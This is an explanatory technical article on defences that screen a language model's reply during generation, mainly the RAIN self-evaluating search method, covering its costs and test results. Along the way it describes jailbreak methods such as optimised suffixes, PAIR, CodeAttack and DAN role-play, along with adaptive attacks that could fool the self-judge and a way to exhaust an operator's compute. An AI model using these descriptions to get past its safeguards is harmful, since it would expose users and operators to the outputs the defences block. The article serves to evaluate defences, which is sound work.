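# Screening a language model's output while it is being written: rewinding, vetoing by a second model, and what they cost at run time

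## How a reply is generated, and where a defence can step in

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but a prompt called a jailbreak can get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Some defences leave the trained model unchanged and act on the reply while the model is still writing it. Some of these delete the last stretch of text and let the model try again. Others let a second program forbid a word, stop the reply or replace it with a refusal.

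### One token at a time

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop is called decoding. A reply of n tokens takes n runs, and its probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the probability of one token given all the text before it. Diffusion models are an exception, since they generate all tokens at once and then refine them (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). The designs relevant here assume step-by-step generation.

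In ordinary decoding, a generated token "becomes fixed and unalterable" (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), so an unsuitable token stays in the context and influences every later choice. Their paper, *RAIN*, proposes a method that lets a model rewind on its own judgement.

The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B before any safety training, and GPT-4 graded 68.6% of the answers as harmful. They then made each answer begin with a short refusal and let the same model continue. The harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase; "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the opening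 words caused the whole difference. When they compared the models before and after safety training, the probabilities each version gave to the tokens of harmful answers differed mostly in the first few tokens.

A model that has begun a harmful reply will also typically continue it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) found this across several model families, including some much newer than Llama-2. This tendency is the main argument for acting on unfinished text, because removing a harmful opening also removes the context that makes a harmful continuation likely.

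### The key-value cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, that the model uses when processing later tokens. Serving software keeps these lists in memory, in the key-value cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the entire text again for each new token. Each decoding step reads the whole cache and adds one new entry per layer.

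The cache is large. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number. A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 320 KiB, so a 500-token reply adds about 156 MiB.

A token's cache entry depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a defence discards tokens 81 to 100 of a reply, the entries up to token 80 are still correct, so rewinding means truncating the cache at that point and decoding from there. Serving systems already do this for speed. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, and the software discards everything after the first rejected guess. In the system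 described in *Resource-Efficient Speculative Decoding for Long-Context LLM Serving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a rejection releases only the end of the cache, and the earlier part stays valid. Several continuations can also share one stored beginning, which helps any defence that tries alternatives from the same point.

Truncating the cache can be slow on some hardware. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that trimming a cache of only 72 tokens took 45 to 50 milliseconds on an Intel laptop-class graphics chip, about as long as a full checking pass of the 8-billion-parameter model being served. Some newer architectures have no such cache. State-space models combine all earlier tokens into one running state, so the last twenty can't simply be subtracted. *ReplaySSM* (2026) avoids this problem by storing the recent inputs and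 moving a pointer forward only past the tokens that the large model accepts, and the next inputs overwrite the rejected ones.

On ordinary data-centre hardware, the larger share of the overhead probably comes from generating tokens. A model that produces 100 tokens, discards the last 20 and writes 20 replacements has taken 120 steps to deliver 100 tokens. If the replacements also fail, replacing them takes more steps.

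### Why reading is faster than writing

A judge, meaning whatever decides that text is harmful, usually has to read text that already exists. Reading is much faster per token than writing because the model processes all the tokens in parallel and uses each weight it fetches from memory many times. This reading phase is called prefill. When a model writes, it has to fetch its weights again for each token and uses them only once before the next step (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

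A rough calculation shows that a model takes much longer to write text than to read it. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Fetching its weights from memory at 2 terabytes a second takes 8 milliseconds for each token written, so writing 500 tokens takes at least 4 seconds. Reading 500 tokens requires about 8 trillion arithmetic operations, at two per parameter per token. Nvidia's A100 chip, with a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, could do that in about 26 milliseconds. Real systems reach neither limit, and operators serve many users in one batch so that they share each fetch, but for the individual user writing remains much slower than reading.

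A model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token whether it is reading text or generating it, but reading takes less time. Much of the later comparison between defences depends on this.

A judge is therefore faster if it reads a passage and returns a single label than if it first writes out its reasoning, because it has to generate every word of that reasoning at the slower rate. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay that guard models (separate models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe) and similar filters added on harmless prompts. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was among the slowest, while most of the others added no more than half a second. A judge also loses most of the speed advantage of reading if it runs after every token, because it then reads only one token per pass. It keeps that advantage if it runs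 after every fiftieth token.

### Where a judge can act

Wang and colleagues sort such defences by whether they act before, during or after the model runs. In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) use a similar division for the 13 methods in their toolkit, which can run several of them at once. For defences that act on unfinished text, the "during" stage needs to be divided further, because checking every token and checking every hundredth token take very different amounts of computation.

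Before generation, the judge has only the prompt to assess. If it blocks the request, the target model (the model whose replies the defence screens) writes nothing, which saves the computation a reply would take. But a user can word a prompt to conceal its purpose.

Before the model adds each token to the text, a defence can change the candidates' probabilities or rule a candidate out. Nothing has to be undone later, but the defence must run hundreds of times per reply and judge each candidate without seeing what would follow it.

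As a compromise, a defence can check the reply at intervals. Any-Depth Alignment, the method of Zhang and colleagues, pauses at regular points, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the stream that reuses the existing cache. It inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into this copy, and the model writes up to 20 further tokens. If those contain a refusal, the user gets the refusal and the reply stops. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original continues. At those settings the model writes up to a fifth more tokens than it delivers. Unless the system buffers the latest tokens, the user may also have read up to 100 of them before the next check.

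A judge that runs after the full reply has the whole text to assess, but it causes the longest delay. There is little evidence that a guard does better with the finished reply than with the prompt alone. Wang and colleagues tested three guards in both positions against nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without a guard, 23.7% of attempts succeeded on average. WildGuard reduced that to 14.3% when it screened prompts and 15.8% when it screened replies. For GuardReasoner the figures were 13.5% and 14.1%, and Llama Guard hardly helped in either position. Screening replies worked better against DrAttack, a method that hides the request inside a harmless-looking prompt. There, GuardReasoner's figure was 8% when it screened prompts and 3% when it screened replies, a difference of five prompts in a hundred. In both positions the guard judged only once. Guard models that read a reply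 as it streams act between these two points.

### Rewinding and vetoing

The system can act on a judge's verdict by rewinding or vetoing. Rewinding means discarding tokens already generated and continuing from an earlier point. Vetoing means forbidding a token, or stopping, discarding or replacing the reply. After a rewind, the model may still give the user a useful answer, whereas a veto on the whole reply usually ends in a refusal.

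If the software always picks the most probable token, rewinding to an earlier point produces the same text again. The second attempt therefore needs a new random draw, adjusted probabilities, or an added instruction.

One design can both rewind and veto. For example, a guard might read a buffer of 50 tokens. If it rejects them, the system rewinds to the start of the buffer, vetoes the token that opened the rejected passage, and lets the model try again. After three failures, the system vetoes the whole reply and sends a refusal.

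### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful reply, so it depends on what counts as harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success; counting 4s as well would have given the same rates or higher ones. The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Their undefended model gave harmful replies to 2% of attempts with one method and 91% with another, so an average depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the change a defence brings within one test is a safer measure.

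A false refusal occurs when the defence blocks or degrades a harmless request. The false refusal rate also depends on the test. On 805 everyday instructions, none of the guards in the same study blocked more than 8.3%. On 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, one version of SelfDefend, a defence that runs a second model alongside the first, blocked 22.1%. A low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, since a system that refused everything would stop every attack.

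Compute overhead is the extra computation a defence needs, relative to the undefended model. Added latency is the response time with the defence minus the response time without it. Response time can be measured to the first word or to the end of the reply, and a defence can lengthen either without much effect on the other. A defence that uses a second model also needs memory to hold that model, even when it is idle.

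Screening can double the computation needed for a reply while adding almost no delay. At 50 milliseconds per token, which is within the usual range for chat that *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives, a model takes 20 seconds to write a 400-token reply. A judge of the same size, running on a second chip, can read each block of 40 tokens while the first model writes the next block. The computation doubles because every token passes through two equally large models. But reading a block takes about as long as writing one token, and only the last block has to be checked after the writing ends, so the reply is complete after 20.05 seconds.

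| Defence | Computation | First word after | Reply complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.05 s | 20 s |
| Parallel judge, text shown at once | 2× | 0.05 s | 20.05 s |
| Parallel judge, each block held until checked | 2× | 2.05 s | 20.05 s |
| Tiny classifier, whole reply held to the end | about 1× | 20 s | 20 s |
| Large judge that starts at the end and writes 400 tokens of reasoning | 3× | 40 s | 40 s |

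The figures exclude the prompt and assume that the judge has its own hardware. On a shared chip, the two models compete for capacity. Li and colleagues, working on speculative decoding, let a draft model run without limits on the same chips as the large model, and total output fell below the level from running the two in turn. Running a judge in parallel works in practice where an operator can spare the capacity. SelfDefend checks the prompt while the target model is processing it, and Wang and colleagues found that the added delay was negligible.

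Defences of this kind can be compared by what judges the output, what happens after a bad verdict, and who bears the burden. The judge can be the target model itself, a second model, or a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations. A bad verdict can lead to anything from blocking one token to discarding the whole reply. The operator has to provide the extra computation and users wait longer, while people with harmless requests bear a further burden whenever the judge is wrong about them.

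## RAIN: how a model searches ahead and rewinds

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference) uses one language model both to write a reply and to judge it. Before the next few words become final, the model drafts several continuations and scores them for harm. A search procedure uses the scores to decide which drafts to pursue. The method does not change the model's weights. Li and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

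They expected this to work because of the hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) that a model learns almost everything it knows in its first, general training, and that later training mostly teaches it which kinds of answer to give. If so, a model without safety training can already write acceptable answers, and a search might find them. The search still needs something to score the drafts. Developers often train a separate model to do this, but the labelling is expensive. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train InstructGPT's scoring model, more than the 31,000 prompts it used in the reinforcement learning that followed. RAIN has the target model score its own drafts, so it needs no second model and no training.

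### The tree of drafts

The search works with short, fixed-length runs of tokens, which Li and colleagues call token sets. The root of the search tree is the user's prompt plus the part of the reply that is already final. Each branch from the root is a candidate for the next token set, and the branches below it are candidates for the one after. A node with nothing below it is a leaf. For each node, the software stores the probability the model gave it, the average score of the drafts that run through it, a visit count, and a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

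In the paper's example, the user asks "How to rob?" and the model drafts two openings, "To rob" and "For robbing". The search follows "To rob", and the model adds "a bank" and "a shop" as possible continuations. The resulting text gets a low score because it is harmful, so the software marks down "To rob", and also "For robbing" because it means much the same. Both openings now rate poorly, so the software has the model draft a third, "Robbing is". Its continuations, "illegal" and "a serious", lead to harmless sentences, so "Robbing is" becomes the next part of the reply.

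### The inner and outer loops

Each round of the inner loop has five steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the root, the software follows the branch with the highest selection score at each level until it reaches a leaf.
2. **Self-evaluate.** The model judges the whole text from the prompt to that leaf, and its answer becomes a score between −1 (harmful) and +1 (harmless).
3. **Update.** The software adds the score to the average of every node on the path and adjusts similar nodes beside the path.
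4. **Extend.** The model samples q continuations of the leaf, and the software attaches them as new leaves with their probabilities.
5. **Rewind.** The search returns to the root and keeps the tree with all its numbers.

RAIN rewinds at the end of every round, even when the draft scored well, to start the next trial. Rewinding takes little compute because of the key-value cache.

When the inner loop stops, the outer loop appends one token set to the reply. The longer text becomes the root of the next search, and this repeats until the model produces the token that ends the reply. RAIN can't rewind past the root, so a harmful token set stays in the reply once appended, and later searches can only choose what follows it. Looking ahead makes this less likely. An opening such as "To rob" isn't clearly harmful on its own, but its average score falls once the search has tried "To rob a bank".

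### The model as its own judge

To evaluate its own output, the model receives a fixed prompt that begins "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful." The conversation follows, then two options, A and B, one labelling the response harmless and the other harmful. Choosing "harmless" gives a score of +1 and choosing "harmful" gives −1.

The software asks the question twice, swapping the two verdicts between A and B the second time, and averages the results. This is because language models tend to favour particular answer labels. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks and traced this tendency mainly to the extra probability that models give some label tokens, such as "A", before taking the options' content into account. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also reports a bias from the order of the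 candidates, worst in smaller models, and corrects it in the same way, by asking twice and averaging. A always comes first in RAIN's prompt, so swapping the verdicts changes both their labels and their positions.

Each score therefore takes two judgements. If the software counts only the chosen option, the average can be −1, 0 or +1. A model that answers "A" whatever the text gets +1 once and −1 once, so its score is 0, which gives the search no information. Without swapping the labels, the same model would have rated every draft harmless or every draft harmful. Swapping cancels out a fixed preference for a label, but it doesn't correct a model that misreads the text the same way both times.

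This bias persists in newer models. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes decisions that reverse when only the order or the labels change, and proposes training a model on several orderings of each question. Because RAIN excludes training, a method from Zheng and colleagues would suit it better. They estimate a model's label preference from a few samples and then correct all later answers for it. With this correction, RAIN might need only one judgement per score, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

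A server could process the conversation once for both judgements, because the two versions of the prompt are identical up to the first option. It can't reuse the cache it built while writing the reply, because the judging prompt puts an instruction before the conversation, which changes every later cache entry.

The judging prompt is also the only place where the developer states what the reply should be like. To make a model more truthful, Li and colleagues replaced the question about harm with one about whether the answer is truthful. For film reviews, they asked whether the review was positive. An attacker can't edit this prompt, since it belongs to the operator. But the conversation that the model judges includes the user's message, so an attacker's text still reaches the judge.

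### From scores to the next branch

A node's value v is the average score of all drafts that begin with the text through that node. For example, the value of "Robbing is" is the average score of "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". Each new score changes the value of every node on the path from the root, so a bad ending lowers the value of the opening that led to it.

If the search always followed the highest value, it might settle on the first acceptable draft and miss a better one. The selection rule therefore adds a bonus for branches that the search has rarely visited:

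selection score = v + c·u, where u = p·√(Σn) / (1 + n)

- v is the node's value.
- p is the probability the model gave this token set, given the text before it.
- n is the node's visit count.
- Σn is the sum of the visit counts of all the candidates at that point, including the node itself.
- c is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. Li and colleagues used c = 2 throughout.

Suppose the search has visited only the first of two candidates. Candidate A has p = 0.6, v = −1 and n = 1, because its one draft scored as harmful. Candidate B has p = 0.3, v = 0 and n = 0. The counts sum to 1. For A, u = 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3, and the selection score is −1 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.4. For B, u = 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.3, and the selection score is 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The search moves to B, although the model gave A twice the probability.

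If A's draft had scored +1 instead, A would lead by 1.6 to 0.6 and the search would stay with it. B's bonus grows with each visit to A, and if A kept scoring +1, the search would switch to B after the sixth visit. Before any visits, Σn is zero and so is every bonus, so the formula can't separate the candidates and RAIN takes the most probable one.

The bonus also shrinks as token sets get longer, because p is a product of token probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give p = 0.028. If two candidates both have that probability and the first keeps scoring +1, the search needs more than 300 visits before it tries the second. So with long token sets, the search will rarely look for a better draft once it has found a harmless one, but it will still leave a harmful draft at once.

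Li and colleagues adapted this rule from an algorithm called PUCT. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, selects its moves with a formula of the same form. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high-value moves and penalises departure from the network's original probabilities. By analogy, RAIN's search should favour harmless text that the model was already fairly likely to write. The match is probably loose, because the result concerns whole-number counts and RAIN also uses fractions.

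### The similarity update

Each score requires two judgements, so Li and colleagues try to use it to evaluate more than one branch. If "To rob" has led to harmful text, "For robbing" probably will too. They measure similarity with Sentence-BERT, a separate pre-trained model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. RAIN stores an average embedding for each node, taken over the drafts that pass through it. It then compares each node on the path with its siblings, the other candidates at the same point.

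If the similarity, sim, exceeds a threshold, the sibling's numbers change as follows (Equation 2 in the paper):

new v = (v·n + γ·sim·score) / (n + γ·sim)

new n = n + γ·sim

The discount γ is at most 1, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.2 in their experiments. The formula is a weighted average in which the borrowed score counts as a fraction of a visit. If a sibling has v = 1 and n = 1, and its similarity to a branch that scored −1 is 0.5, its v would drop to (1 − 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.82.

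The paper's example doesn't follow from this equation. Li and colleagues take γ = 1, a score of −1 for "To rob a bank", and a similarity of 0.5 between "To rob" and the unvisited "For robbing". They state that the value of "For robbing" goes from 0 to −0.5 and its count from 0 to 0.5. The count is right, but the equation gives a value of (0 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1)) / (0 + 0.5) = −1. The stated −0.5 is only the numerator. When n = 0, the factor γ·sim cancels from the numerator and denominator, so an unvisited node receives the full score, whatever the similarity.

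The difference can change the path of the search. The table continues the example of candidates A and B with γ = 0.2, and assumes that a similarity of 0.5 passes the threshold.

| Treatment of B after A scores −1 | Value of B | Selection score of A | Selection score of B | Next branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similarity update | 0 | −0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Score multiplied by γ·sim, as in the paper's example | −0.10 | −0.37 | 0.47 | B |
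| Equation 2 as printed | −1 | −0.37 | −0.43 | A |

With the printed equation, the search goes back to A, the branch that has just failed. The harm is limited in this case because, if A's next draft also scores −1, A's selection score falls to −0.41 while B's rises to −0.26, and the search reaches B one round late. One harmless draft there would then raise B's value from −1 to 0.67, because the borrowed scores carry little weight. Li and colleagues introduced the threshold and the discount to guard against inaccurate embeddings, but the discount cancels out for an unvisited node, so only the threshold protects its value.

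Two claims in the RAIN paper also need qualifying because the method uses Sentence-BERT. The paper states that a model's capacity for alignment is "entirely self-contained", and that RAIN uses as much memory as ordinary generation. But Sentence-BERT is a second model that the operator must load and run, and its measurements influence which drafts the search explores. It isn't used to judge whether a text is harmful, it needs no training for this purpose, and it uses little memory compared with a target model with tens of billions of parameters.

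### Adding new branches

Sometimes every candidate at a point leads to harmful text, so no selection rule can help. While the software chooses among a node's branches, it checks how much their average embeddings vary. If they vary very little and all the values are low, the candidates express nearly the same bad idea, so the software adds one more branch, which is how "Robbing is" enters the tree.

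The same model writes the new branch, so RAIN can only find answers that the model has some real chance of writing. If a jailbreak made refusals so unlikely that only 1 draft in 100 opened with one, ten independent drafts would include a refusal only about 10% of the time. The model may still change direction at later points in the search, but by then the harmful opening is final.

### When the search stops and what it keeps

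Three settings determine when the inner loop ends: the minimum number of rounds T_m, the maximum number T, and a value threshold V. After T_m rounds, the search stops as soon as the most-visited branch from the root has a value of at least V. Otherwise it stops after T rounds. The minimum prevents a single lucky judgement from ending the search, and the maximum limits the computation.

With T_m = 3 and T = 20, for instance, an easy prompt may need three rounds per token set, while a prompt that keeps producing harmful drafts uses all twenty. Every round takes two judgements and q new drafts, and the user never sees most of those drafts. Li and colleagues found that RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on their larger models.

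The published text and the algorithm differ on how the outer loop then chooses the next token set. In the text, Li and colleagues turn the visit counts of the root's branches into probabilities and use those to choose, which amounts to a random draw. In the algorithm, they take the most-visited branch, and another version of their paper gives that rule in the text as well. The algorithm's rule is clearly better for a safety method, because a random draw can pick a branch that the search has rejected. If three branches have counts of 6, 3 and 1, and the last has only one visit because its draft scored −1, the algorithm always picks the first, while a random draw picks the rejected branch one time in ten. If every search ended with these counts, a reply of ten randomly drawn token sets would contain at least one rejected set about 65% of the time.

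Both rules rely on visit counts, which are steadier than values. A branch can have a perfect value after a single draft that scores +1, but a high visit count usually means the branch has kept a good value over several drafts, since the search tends to return to branches that score well.

RAIN has no veto. If the search uses all T rounds without reaching V, the algorithm still appends the most-visited branch, even if its value is −1. A RAIN reply contains a refusal only when the model wrote one among its drafts and the search favoured it.

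## RAIN: what the tests found and how much slower it runs

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on open models from 2023 and earlier, mainly Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of these models had no safety training. The results are therefore dated, and even the newest model in the later re-runs is from 2024.

### Harmless replies to sensitive questions

The main test used HH, Anthropic's collection of sensitive questions that can draw a harmful answer without a jailbreak. GPT-4 labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. On LLaMA 30B, the share of harmless replies rose from 82.2% with ordinary generation to 97.0% with RAIN. It rose much less on smaller models, from 64.4% to 69.3% on LLaMA 7B and from 81.2% to 86.6% on LLaMA-2 7B.

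Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the model wrote 500 complete replies and picked the one it judged best. This raised LLaMA 30B to only 88.1%, although it took 500 times as long as writing one reply. It made no difference on LLaMA 7B and added half a point on LLaMA-2 7B. RAIN did better on all three models, and on LLaMA 30B it took less than a hundredth of the time.

Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of replies out of 202, so the test probably used about that many questions. If so, the gains on the two 7B models are ten or eleven replies each, which could be chance, and the gain on LLaMA 30B is 30 replies, which is unlikely to be chance.

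On GPT-neo, an older family of models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN did about as well as ordinary generation. Helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, fell slightly on small models and hardly at all on large ones. In one published example, a user asks for a music producer's home address. The model gives a street address under ordinary generation, but with RAIN it replies that it doesn't have the address and suggests his official website.

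To check GPT-4's labels, Li and colleagues had ten people who did not write the paper rate replies from LLaMA-2 13B in shuffled order. The raters found 89.5% of the ordinary replies and 96.6% of the RAIN replies harmless, while GPT-4 labeled 91.1% and 98.3% harmless. Both sets of ratings show an improvement of about 7 points, but the raters found 3.4% of the RAIN replies harmful, twice GPT-4's 1.7%. GPT-4's labels therefore seem more reliable for measuring the improvement than for measuring how many harmful replies remain.

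### Attacks with optimised suffixes

A harder test used AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. Each request was followed by a suffix that an attack program had optimised to make the model comply. The targets were three sizes of Vicuna, a chat model made by training LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations. In the white-box version, the attacker has the model's weights and optimises a new suffix for every model and request. In the transferred version, the attacker uses one suffix for all of them.

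| Attack | Generation | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Ordinary | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| White-box | RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Transferred | Ordinary | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transferred | RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

The figures are attack success rates. RAIN stopped about a sixth of the successful white-box attacks on the smallest model and four fifths of those on the largest. Li and colleagues optimised the shared suffix on Vicuna 7B and 13B, so only the 33B column measures transfer to a new model.

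The white-box attacker knows the model's weights but doesn't take RAIN into account. The attacker's suffix makes compliance likely in ordinary generation, but RAIN's search can still find a refusal among its drafts. An attacker who knew about the search could also optimise the suffix to make the model label its own harmful text as harmless, because the model also reads the user's message when it judges its drafts. Li and colleagues state in a footnote that they "do not claim robustness against adaptive attacks", which are attacks designed with the defence in mind. The table's results therefore apply only to attackers who don't adjust to RAIN.

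The RAIN paper also reports the white-box attack on LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which does have safety training, with parts of the method removed one after another. The attack succeeded 19% of the time against the full method, 22% without the similarity update, 25% after also removing the step that adds new branches, and 27% after also removing the bonus for rarely visited branches. Together, the three parts lower the success rate by only 8 percentage points. The paper gives no rate for this model without RAIN, so the effect of the remaining parts, self-evaluation and a search that follows the highest value, is unknown.

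### How well the models judged themselves

Li and colleagues measured how often each model's verdict on HH replies agreed with GPT-4's, which random guessing would do half the time. LLaMA agreed 52% of the time at 7B, 60% at 13B, 81% at 30B and 84% at 65B. LLaMA-2 agreed 52% at 7B, 61% at 13B and 98% at 70B.

| Model | Accuracy as judge | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, RAIN | Share of harmful replies removed |
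|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 35.6% | 30.7% | 14% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 18.8% | 13.4% | 29% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 8.9% | 1.7% | 81% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 83% |

RAIN removed far fewer harmful replies where the judge was close to chance. A simple model of the search explains why. In this model, the judge scores each draft +1 or −1, is right with probability a whether the draft is harmful or harmless, and makes its mistakes independently. Harmless drafts then average 2a − 1 and harmful drafts average −(2a − 1), a difference of 4a − 2. That difference is 0.08 when the judge is 52% accurate and 1.24 when it is 81% accurate.

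With a difference of 0.08, which of two branches looks better after a few drafts depends on luck. The search would need about 310 drafts of each branch to put the harmless one ahead more than four times in five, compared with about ten at 61% accuracy and one at 81%. Writing 310 drafts per branch for every few words of a reply is impractical. When the values are nearly equal, the bonus for rarely visited branches also determines most selections. That bonus favours text the model was already likely to write, so the result is close to ordinary generation.

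The estimate of ten drafts may also explain how LLaMA-2 13B removed 81% of its harmful replies with a judge that was wrong 39% of the time. A weak judge can still be useful if the search averages many of its verdicts and the judge doesn't keep making the same mistake.

The results for the best of 500 replies suggest that the same mistakes recur. If LLaMA 30B's errors were independent and every question equally difficult, choosing at random among the replies it approved would give a harmless one about 95% of the time, but the measured figure was 88.1%. Li and colleagues argue instead that the space of possible replies is too large for random sampling to search well. Both explanations could be true, and RAIN reached 97.0% with the same judge, which shows that its search contributed something.

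The accuracy figures, including the 98% for LLaMA-2 70B, are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report missed harm and false alarms separately. If 90% of the replies in a test are harmless, a judge that calls every reply harmless is right 90% of the time but prevents no harm.

The film-review test is further evidence that the judge, not the search, limited RAIN's gains on the 7B models. When the task was to continue a review positively, RAIN raised the share of positive reviews from 62.1% to 82.1% on LLaMA 7B, from 72.5% to 94.4% on Alpaca 7B (another LLaMA derivative), and from 64.4% to 89.1% on Vicuna 7B. Each gain is at least four times the gain in harmlessness on LLaMA 7B, probably because a small model can recognise a positive review more easily than a harmful answer. Li and colleagues did not, however, measure how accurately the models judged reviews.

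Truthfulness improved less. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers rose from 69.2% to 74.1%, and nearly all the answers remained informative. This is unsurprising, because a model that has learned a misconception will tend to approve it when judging its own answer.

### Running time

On the HH questions, RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times as long on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times as long on LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues don't name the hardware. At these ratios, a reply that normally takes 20 seconds would take between 76 and 87 seconds. An operator could show each token set as soon as it became final, so the user could start reading before the whole reply was done.

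On the project's code page, Li and colleagues note that the overhead is smaller for larger, safer models. The stopping rule may explain this. A search ends early only if its most-visited branch has a high enough average score, so it ends quickly when draft after draft is judged harmless. If the threshold were 0.8, a branch with one draft scored −1 would need nine scored +1 to reach it. A prompt that keeps producing a mixture of harmful and harmless drafts can therefore use the maximum number of rounds for every token set.

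This is an inference from the algorithm, because the paper doesn't report how many rounds the searches took. The three ratios fit the inference but can't confirm it, because the models also differ in size and in how accurately they judge.

The published ratios cover only models with at least 30 billion parameters, so if the inference is right, they leave out the slowest cases. A 7B model that judges correctly 52% of the time would give most branches an average score near zero, and the search would seldom reach a high threshold. RAIN would then be slowest, relative to ordinary generation, on the models it helps least.

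The ratios also come only from HH questions, not from prompts with an attack suffix. In the earlier example, each token set took 3 to 20 rounds. If running time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and an easy reply with 3 rounds per set takes four times as long as ordinary generation, a reply that uses all 20 would take about 27 times as long. An attacker could send prompts that force the maximum number of rounds to use up the operator's computing capacity, even if none produced a harmful reply.

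### Later tests by other teams

Two later papers used RAIN as a baseline for their own methods, so neither team had much reason to tune it. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on versions of LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o judging the replies. With RAIN, the share of requests that got a harmful reply from LLaMA 7B fell from 100% to 95% on AdvBench and from 96% to 95% on SafeRLHF. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 71% to 68% on AdvBench but rose from 85% to 89% on SafeRLHF.

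A judge with near-chance accuracy would produce small, inconsistent changes like these. Li, Wang and colleagues also compared methods of scoring unfinished text from LLaMA 7B. Self-evaluation was less accurate than a separately trained scoring model that read the text only up to natural breaks. Their method places these breaks where the language model is unsure of its next token. RAIN's token sets have a fixed length and can end mid-phrase, which probably makes them harder to judge.

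Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, tested RAIN on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba. Averaged over nine sets of attacks, the success rate fell from 23.7% to 8.3%. The results varied widely between attacks:

- Against prompts that a random search had optimised, success fell from 83% to zero.
- Against PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, it fell from 45.1% to 11.0%.
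- Against one form of CodeAttack, which hides the request in a piece of code for the model to complete, it fell from 96.9% to 49.6%.
- Against role-play prompts known as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), it hardly changed, from 42.8% to 39.7%.

Suffixes like those in the original paper succeeded only 7% of the time without any defence and 5% or 6% with RAIN, so this test can't confirm the large reductions on Vicuna. False refusals were rare with RAIN, occurring on 2.2% of 805 everyday instructions and none of 775 harmless requests that sound suspicious.

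Yin and colleagues also timed RAIN and found that replies took only 24% longer than without a defence, whereas the original paper reported roughly four times as long. The two figures probably describe different procedures. For the timing, Yin and colleagues made the model always choose the most probable token (a temperature of 0), which leaves RAIN's search with no alternative drafts to choose between. Several drafts and two judgements per round would also be hard to fit into 24% of extra time. They may well have run a simplified version, and because they used the same software for the attack tests, those results may not describe the full search either.

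The timing sample was also small, with five harmless and five harmful prompts run three times each, one request at a time, on the team's own server. The harmful prompts were direct requests of a kind the undefended model already refused or answered safely 95% of the time, so they don't show how much RAIN slows the model under attack. Li, Wang and colleagues used a single Nvidia RTX A6000 or L40S graphics card and published times for their own method and four others, but not for RAIN. So neither paper provides a reliable independent timing of the full search.

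### Moving the cost into training

Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the delay by using RAIN to generate a set of replies and then training the model on them. The trained model would answer at normal speed, and the operator would run the search only once, to generate those replies. The researchers left this for future work.

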